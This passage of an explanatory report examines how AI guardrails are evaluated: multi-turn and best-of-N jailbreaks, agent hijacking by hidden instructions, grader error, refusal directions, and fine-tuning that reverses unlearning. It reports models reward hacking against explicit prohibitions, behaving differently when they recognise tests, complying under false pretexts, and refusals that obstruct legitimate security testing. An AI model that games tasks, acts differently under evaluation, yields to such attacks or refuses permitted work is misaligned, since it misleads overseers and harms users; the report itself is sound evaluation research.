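The models' ranking also changes between single prompts and conversations. Gemma had the fourth-highest failure rate on single prompts and the lowest in conversation. Phi-4 and gpt-oss had the same failure rate on single prompts, but Phi-4 failed considerably more often over several turns. A company that picked a model for a customer-service chatbot based on single-prompt results could easily choose the wrong one.

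The study also compared five conversational strategies. Their success rates against any one model differed by at most 16 percentage points, while the success rate of any one strategy differed by at least 56 points between the strongest and weakest models. Training a model to resist one strategy would probably not be enough, because the weak models failed against all five.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to developers' priorities. Meta leaves much of the work on safety to the companies that build on its models, whereas Google describes strict safety procedures for Gemma. They inferred this explanation from the developers' documents and did not test it. Gemma's result might also be due to its size. The version they used has only one billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama, and a model that small may fail to keep track of a long manipulative conversation.

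It isn't clear how much of the increase comes from the length of the conversation itself. An attacker in a conversation can adjust after each refusal and gets more chances to succeed. To separate these effects, a tester could give the single-prompt attacker as many attempts as the conversation has turns, with no memory of earlier attempts. The team also warns of false positives and negatives from the judge.

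Cisco's definition of failure is also much broader than CAISI's. It covers 102 kinds of threat, including bias and the disclosure of private instructions, and only 65 of the 1,024 single prompts asked for malicious code. Cisco's percentages are not comparable with CAISI's compliance rates. All eight models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Did GLM-5.2 refuse or not?

Testers disagree most sharply about GLM-5.2. It refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But CAISI found that it refused most malicious cyber questions, even with a jailbreak.

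Differences in task type, wording, hosting or grading might each explain the results. Task type has the most evidence behind it, much of it from CAISI. The same copy of GLM-5.2 that refused most of the questions never refused during CAISI's ten exploit tasks. CAISI and SaferAI therefore agree on the part of CAISI's work that most resembles SaferAI's cyber test.

Tests of the successor model show the same pattern. The AI security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage simulated cyberattacks, and it refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 and found that the unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic sells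 closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but this finding favors Z.ai.

| Tester | Model and host | Type of request | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, CAISI's servers | 30 malicious cyber questions | Most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, CAISI's servers | Ten exploit tasks | None |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | None |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3, official weights | 13 simulated cyberattacks | None |
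| Anthropic | GLM-5.3, unmodified | Harmful requests | About as many as Anthropic's models |

Irregular had also tested GLM-5.2. Its report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, gives no count of refusals, but it describes a model that worked on the attacks and often got through the early stages before failing. The model seems to have failed for lack of skill rather than because a guardrail stopped it. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

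Wording probably contributes too, since CAISI's questions included a malicious purpose and its exploit tasks did not. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot shows that the stated purpose matters even when the type of task stays the same, and Z.ai's models may be especially sensitive to it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic got GLM-5.3 to comply 64% of the time by giving it a false pretext. These tests still cannot separate the effects of the wording and the task.

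Hosting is a poor explanation for the cyber results. SaferAI saw fewer refusals than CAISI, but if it used a hosted copy, any filters there would have added refusals. To explain the difference, the host would have had to make the model more willing to help, perhaps through a different system prompt. That is possible but unnecessary to assume, because CAISI also saw no refusals on its exploit tasks, which it ran on its own servers.

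Grading can explain only a small part of the difference. CAISI's graders counted a response as compliant only if it complied fully, so a model that evaded every question could score zero for both refusal and compliance. But CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber questions. Graders are unlikely to misjudge the exploit tasks, because an agent either keeps using its tools or stops.

The disagreement on biology is smaller and harder to settle. CAISI found GLM-5.2 fairly willing to answer sensitive questions, but less so than other Chinese models. SaferAI's tasks were dual-use, meaning the knowledge involved serves medicine as well as weapons. If they were milder than CAISI's questions, the same model could have refused some of CAISI's and none of SaferAI's. CAISI ran no long biology tasks that might help compare the two sets of results, as the exploit tasks do for cyber.

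The Next Web reports that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing its requests. A developer can therefore block this kind of work, at least on a service it controls, but the same refusals would hinder a security team testing its own systems. SaferAI's comparison does not show whether the refusals came from Claude's training or from Anthropic's filters.

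### Open and closed models under pressure

Open and closed models can look similarly safe on plain requests. Falcon3 and Claude were the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request from FAR.AI, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched Anthropic's models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an earlier comparison of many models, also found that the two groups were generally about equally safe, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower.

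The gap tends to widen when the tester adapts its attacks to the model. The company Superagent.sh carried out the *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned and published. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than the three open-weight models on standard benchmarks, and its safeguards held up much better than theirs under automated red-teaming that adapted to each model.

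Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, shows an even larger spread in how often hidden instructions can take over an agent. iAfrica reports that attackers allowed up to 15 attempts compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. As with repeated requests, the success rate depends on the number of attempts. If each attack independently worked about 17% of the time, 15 attacks would compromise the agent about 94% of the time.

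These are the extremes, and closed models do not always do well. The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without completing its task. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. That agrees with Irregular's finding, described by Help Net Security, that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code to reach correct answers after the testers had explicitly forbidden it.

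Closed models can also be easy to jailbreak. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works across many harmful requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. When determined testers can eventually break almost every model, cost is more informative than a success rate because it still distinguishes a model that takes an afternoon to break from one that takes weeks.

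Gray Swan sells AI security, but it says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia. That partnership could raise doubts about Gray Swan's independence, but the company still published a very poor result for an Nvidia model.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), also from December, introduces a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with the benchmarking company's own test of common adversarial techniques. The index gives credit for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, so a model that refuses everything cannot get the top score.

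The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This narrow scope makes it easier to score a refusal as correct, but it leaves out the dual-use requests on which SaferAI and CAISI seemed to disagree. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model helps with exploit development when the user states no malicious purpose.

Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, and Cisco and Gray Swan are among its other supporters. Some of these companies publish open-weight models, and some sell protection for them. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. As in CAISI's comparison, part of a closed model's lead may therefore come from its filters.

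## What counts of failures can and cannot prove

Testers report guardrail test results in several forms, such as the share of requests answered, a count of zero failures, or the hours taken to find a jailbreak. Each form supports some conclusions about a model but not others.

### One failure and many refusals

A single reproducible failure proves that a model can fail, however many other attempts it refused. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe red-teaming used to show this as an "existence proof". No number of refusals proves that a model can't fail, because a tester tries only some of the possible inputs and the next one might work.

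The failure has to be reproducible because a model's output is partly random, and the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Other people can check a failure if the tester records the request, the settings and the exact version of the model. Checking is easier with an open-weight model because a downloaded copy stays the same.

The same reasoning explains why prompt tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. A test covers a tiny part of all possible inputs, and the rest may produce worse answers than any it found. Further testing can raise the bound but not lower it, and tampering with the weights can raise it further. Capability tests have the same limit. When two OpenAI models solved UK AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack in December 2026, the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI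 models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

An average compliance rate depends on which requests the tester chose, so it is not a lower bound in this sense. The rate may be lower than in ordinary use if the requests are blatantly malicious, and higher if they have already fooled other models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that red-teaming reveals where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. A probability of failure is meaningful only for a stated distribution of prompts.

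### What a run of refusals rules out

A test with no failures still provides evidence if the tester drew the requests at random from a larger collection. Suppose the model fails on a share p of that collection. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

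If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of tests of that size would have found at least one failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that refused all 30 requests in a test the size of CAISI's cyber set might therefore still answer almost one in ten requests of the same kind. The formula works for refusals too. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks, which is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 26% on such tasks.

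Even a large test can miss a failure rate that would produce many failures once a model has many users. Most tests of a few hundred requests would not detect a rate of 0.1%, which amounts to 1,000 failures in every million requests.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester puts 30 requests to a model ten times each, the 300 answers are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. The bound on its failure rate for new requests therefore stays close to 9.5%, rather than 1%. Few testers draw their requests at random, since nobody has a complete list of malicious requests. They write requests that seem important or realistic, so the bound strictly applies only to the larger set of requests that the same people might have written.

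### Why the bound fails against a search

Random testing can put an upper bound on how common weak points are, but it does not measure how hard they are to find, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. They try a wording, see how the model responds and adjust it, or they start with an attack that someone else has published. If one input in a million gets past the guardrails, a random test of 1,000 inputs will miss all such inputs 99.9% of the time, but an attacker needs to find only one.

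FAR.AI's tests of four closed models show how much a directed search can matter. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks |
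|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. A confidence bound based on the random attacks alone would have put the rate below about 8%, which would have been correct for random attacks but far too low for expert-guided ones.

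The counts of zero successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist known techniques. With 1,000 random attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. But that bound applies only to random combinations of the techniques in FAR.AI's collection, which are all public, and an attacker might invent a new technique.

### Search effort as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other, roughly 40 times as long. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail record would have shown no difference between these two.

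The effort also varies with the subject and the type of model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts it at five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. UK AISI's red team, which Davies leads, later took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

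A single search time also depends on luck. If two models are equally hard to break and a tester has the same chance of success in every minute of searching, one search will still take at least twice as long as the other about two-thirds of the time. A gap of 40-fold or more would arise only about one time in 20, so the difference UK AISI found is probably real, but a small difference between single searches is weak evidence that one model is harder to break.

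UK AISI timed only how long experts took to find each jailbreak the first time. The 10-minute jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, and once someone publishes the seven-hour one, others will be able to repeat it in minutes, as FAR.AI did with an old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. UK AISI also cautions that the times don't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

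The time needed to find a jailbreak overstates how well an open-weight model is protected because, as UK AISI notes, attackers can instead remove the trained refusals with few resources.

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its press release puts the cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,200, because the search never succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* more carefully reports only that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. An unlucky search can cost more than average, so a failed search doesn't prove that the average cost is higher than the amount spent. If FAR.AI spent $14,200 and every attack had the same small chance of success, the failed search implies with 95% confidence only that the average cost of finding a jailbreak is at least about $4,700.

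### Repeated attempts

If a request has a chance p of getting a harmful answer on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on five small open-weight models. They put 313 harmful requests to each model without any jailbreak. For each request, they first took the answer the model produces when it always chooses the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers.

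| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated grader judged the answers, and its mistakes could explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would make about 63% of the requests appear to have failed. But only 17.9% of requests appeared to fail for Olmo-3-7B with the same grader, so it can have wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of that model's answers. If the grader is equally accurate on all five models, most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B must be real.

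Small changes in wording mattered too. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of the requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. A tester who tries only one wording of each request may therefore miss a weakness that a user could find by accident.

An average failure rate does not show how quickly failures will accumulate with repeated attempts. Suppose a model answers one of 100 harmful requests when each is tried once. If every request has a 1% chance of being answered on each attempt, trying each one 100 times will produce a harmful answer to about 63 of them. If the model always answers that one request and never answers the other 99, trying each one 100 times will still produce harmful answers to only one.

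Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation between requests to predict the results of longer attacks. They make n attempts at each request and estimate a number, α, that describes how the chances of success vary. They then predict the share of requests that will fail within N attempts:

share failing within N = 1 − (1 − share failing within n) × (n/N)^α

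For example, if 60% of requests fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should fail within 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also reverse as attempts increase. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th.

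Comparing success rates is misleading if the testers allowed different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method was credited with a success if at least one of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the second was judged on one answer per request. With 392 attempts, even a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

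They also gave Llama 2 7B each of the plain requests from another study 50 times, with a setting that made its answers more varied. It gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, although the graders were not identical. Much of the jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from repeated attempts.

### Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks

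Testers often try several jailbreaks and report the result for the most effective one, as CAISI did with 30 public jailbreaks and 30 cyber requests. This inflates the result because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose all 30 jailbreaks are equally good, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding on any request. Each will succeed on three of the 30 requests on average, but some will succeed on none and others on six or seven. The highest score will average about 22%, more than double the true rate.

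A separate development set, like the one in CAISI's hijacking tests, removes this bias. The winner's luck on the development set does not carry over to the test set, where the winner in this example would score 10% on average. A larger set also reduces the bias, because chance affects the scores less. With 300 requests instead of 30, the highest score would average about 14%.

Selection makes a model look weaker against any single jailbreak than it is, so it cannot explain why GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's cyber questions. But an attacker can try all 30 jailbreaks on a request, and would succeed 96% of the time if the jailbreaks succeeded independently. The real figure would probably be lower, because some requests fail with every jailbreak, but it could still be far above the best single jailbreak's 22%.

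### Errors by the grader

Most tests use a language model to decide whether each answer is harmful. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. When real failures are rare, even a good grader can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that a model answers 2% of harmful requests, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader would produce these results:

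| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. When failures are common, the same grader underestimates the rate. It would score a true rate of 94% as about 85%, so it makes safe and unsafe models look more alike than they are.

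Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example it gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. To use the formula, a tester needs people to check how often the grader was right on a sample of answers, and the size of that sample limits the precision of the result. If people check only 100 harmless answers, uncertainty about the grader's specificity alone gives the corrected 2% rate a margin of about five percentage points either way. The correction removes the bias, but with a margin that wide it does not show that the model ever failed.

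Some graders are too inaccurate for their results to be corrected. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a safety classifier and three general chat models as graders. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers but also raised false alarms, which would inflate the success rate by about a sixth. The chat models caught between 6% and 65%, so the weakest would have reported about one-fifteenth of the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is close to zero. For a grader that catches 6% of harmful answers, the denominator is at most 0.06, so the correction would multiply any error in the observed rate at least 16 times.

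Graders may also be more accurate on one model than another, and even equal accuracy can make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. They also cite a real case in which graders frequently mistook a particular safe response by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. A tester who compares models should therefore check the grader separately on each.

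Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack can seem to succeed simply because it generates many answers for the grader to misjudge. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. People should therefore read the flagged answers before treating any of them as proof of a failure.

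### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some methods estimate the probability of failures that an ordinary test would probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

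Such a forecast is useful for planning, but it assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests and that attackers will not adapt to the model. It can predict the results of many similar attempts by different people, but not what happens when one of them finds a better method.

Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They sample answers from a version of the model that they have made more willing to give harmful answers, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which ordinary sampling of that size would usually estimate as zero. The method requires access to the model's weights, so anyone can use it on an open-weight model.

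The estimates also predicted the risk from requests that had been held back. But these were drawn at random from 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the held-back set and the data used to make the estimates. This makes the result weaker evidence about entirely new requests.

Developers of closed models can also forecast failures from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In the largest error for GPT-5.4, the team predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, and it occurred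 35.2 times. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, though they did better where the rate had changed substantially.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers of open-weight models also cannot see the conversations people have with downloaded copies, but they could use public collections of chatbot conversations instead. When OpenAI tried this with one such collection, WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to be informative about common failures.

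### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which may not be true if it can tell the two apart. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

A model may recognise a test without acting differently in it. But if it is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured compliance rate will be lower than its rate in real use, and running more tests of the same kind will reduce the random error without correcting this bias. Realistic test requests reduce the problem. Realism matters most for requests that state no malicious purpose, because an openly malicious request may look just as much like a test when it comes from a real user.

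## Tests that inspect or alter the weights

A prompt test records a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can also examine the calculations in between, or change the weights and test the altered model. CAISI did neither in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2. Most of the public evidence from these two kinds of test comes from academic researchers, UK AISI and OpenAI.

### What a tester can do with the weights

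When a model processes a prompt, each layer turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. These numbers are the model's activations, and a tester who has the weights can record all of them. The tester can also calculate gradients, which measure how much an output would change if one weight or activation changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, so anyone who can calculate them can also fine-tune the model.

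Outside testers of closed models seldom get this much access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that companies often let testers only send prompts and read the answers, and give them days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who wait for the public release can send only a limited number of requests, which may give them too few answers for a reliable result.

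The main limit on testing a downloaded copy is the cost of computing. A tester can send the model the same request thousands of times, and other people can repeat the test without asking the developer. But a download usually doesn't include the developer's own test results, which Charnock and colleagues list among the information that helps evaluators find blind spots.

### How models represent refusal

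Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one such direction controls refusal. When the researchers suppressed this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too.

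Later studies found that refusal is more complicated than this account suggests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified families of directions in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, spanning up to five dimensions, and every direction in a family could control refusal. A tester who finds one such direction therefore can't assume it is the only one, and checking that single pattern of activity may not show whether a model's trained refusals are working.

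Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline. Some were harmful, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something the model could not do. Each set had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

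Strengthening any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, for example whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Suppressing the safety direction was more selective. It removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests.

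Joad and colleagues' explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to a subject or style. Their results also show why this sort of experiment is a poor way to locate a failure. If pushing a model in any of 11 directions makes it refuse, researchers can't tell from the refusal which direction the model normally uses.

Other research separates recognising a harmful request from refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. Slightly later in the input, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, but not always. According to a review of this research in *Minionese* (2026), a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still internally represents the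 request as harmful.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model responsible for its safety behaviour. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) distinguishes attention heads, the units that relate one piece of the text to another, that detect harmful content from those that help produce a refusal. The researchers assigned these roles by observing how each head responded to chosen prompts, so different prompts might give somewhat different lists of heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds that safety behaviour relies too heavily on a small share of the heads, and proposes a training method to spread it across more heads.

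Measuring harm detection separately from refusal could make a guardrail test more informative. GLM-5.2 never refused during CAISI's ten exploit tasks, and prompts alone could not show why. Anyone with the weights could try to measure the model's internal signal for harm during those tasks. If the signal was weak, the model probably did not classify the tasks as harmful, though this might reflect a deliberate choice by Z.ai to treat exploit development as legitimate. A strong signal would mean that the model detected the harm but did not refuse, which would be a different problem for Z.ai to fix.

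The measurement might not work well on GLM-5.2. Joad and colleagues used models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters and mostly short prompts. A much larger model that uses software tools over hundreds of messages may represent harm differently, or only at some moments.

### Finding a location and changing it

Even correctly locating where a model stores a fact may be of little use to a developer who wants to repair the model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could state correctly.

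To locate a fact, the researchers first disturbed the model's processing of a key name. For example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a 92% probability as the city where the Space Needle stands, but only 0.1% after they scrambled the landmark's name. They then copied in activations from the undisturbed run, a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brought back the right answer, those layers seemed to carry the fact.

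The researchers then edited the weights in different layers to make the model give a false answer, and compared each edit's success with the fact's location. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's location raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were good places to edit regardless of which fact was being changed. Hase and colleagues found a closer relationship between location and success when they redesigned the editing task to resemble the method of locating facts, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

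Research on unlearning, which means changing a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge, supports the same conclusion. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the knowledge.

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, which is a problem for all these studies. Comparing one method of locating facts with another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with *LACUNA*, a pair of test models in which they chose where the facts would be stored. They taught the models personal details of 1,200 fictional people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own randomly selected 5% of the eligible weights.

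The researchers then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove the details of people in three of the groups. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers applied a simple method to the weights that actually stored the details, it removed them more thoroughly and withstood those attacks.

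This need not contradict Hase and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit made the model give a new answer, which an edit can do by overriding a fact that remains elsewhere in the network. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the old information was gone, and location does appear to matter for that. Their models are also artificial. Ordinary training does not confine a subject to 5% of the weights, so knowledge in ordinary models may have no location as definite as the ones in LACUNA.

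Inspection can give guardrail auditors evidence about the stage at which a safeguard failed, such as detection or refusal. It cannot yet identify particular weights reliably enough for a developer to know what to repair. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of unlearning, sensibly uses evidence about location as only one input when deciding which weights to change.

### Eleven attacks on defended models

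Testers can run a tampering test without knowing where a safeguard is located. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of tampering tests with prompt tests.

The researchers started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of dual-use biology. They saved eight versions from each method, at different points in the process, and added one model that another team had published, for a total of 65. They also tested nine existing versions of the same model. Other developers had trained eight of these to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with everything.

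The researchers used 11 attacks. Five changed only the input, using either automated searches for effective text or prompts in ordinary language. The other six were tampering attacks. Two disturbed the model's internal activity, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. One of the fine-tuning attacks used harmless text unrelated to biology.

They measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The questions cover knowledge related to biological threats but nothing directly dangerous. The table shows results for the best version from each method. The last column scores conversation quality separately, because an unlearning method can also damage the model's other abilities.

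| Unlearning method | Biology score, no attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
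| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Across the eight methods, the best input attack brought the average score to 32% and the best tampering attack brought it to 61%. With Representation Rerouting, the model still scored only 28% after five kinds of input attack, so a tester using only prompts could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering brought the score back to 66%, close to the original 70%.

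Only Tamper Attack Resistance, which its developers designed to withstand fine-tuning, held up. That seems a small achievement because few people would want to use the model, which had a conversation score of 1.2 and often had difficulty writing fluently.

The knowledge also returned quickly. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, each of which is one update of the weights. They could raise the biology score by more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from several studies, in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

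### Using tampering to predict new jailbreaks

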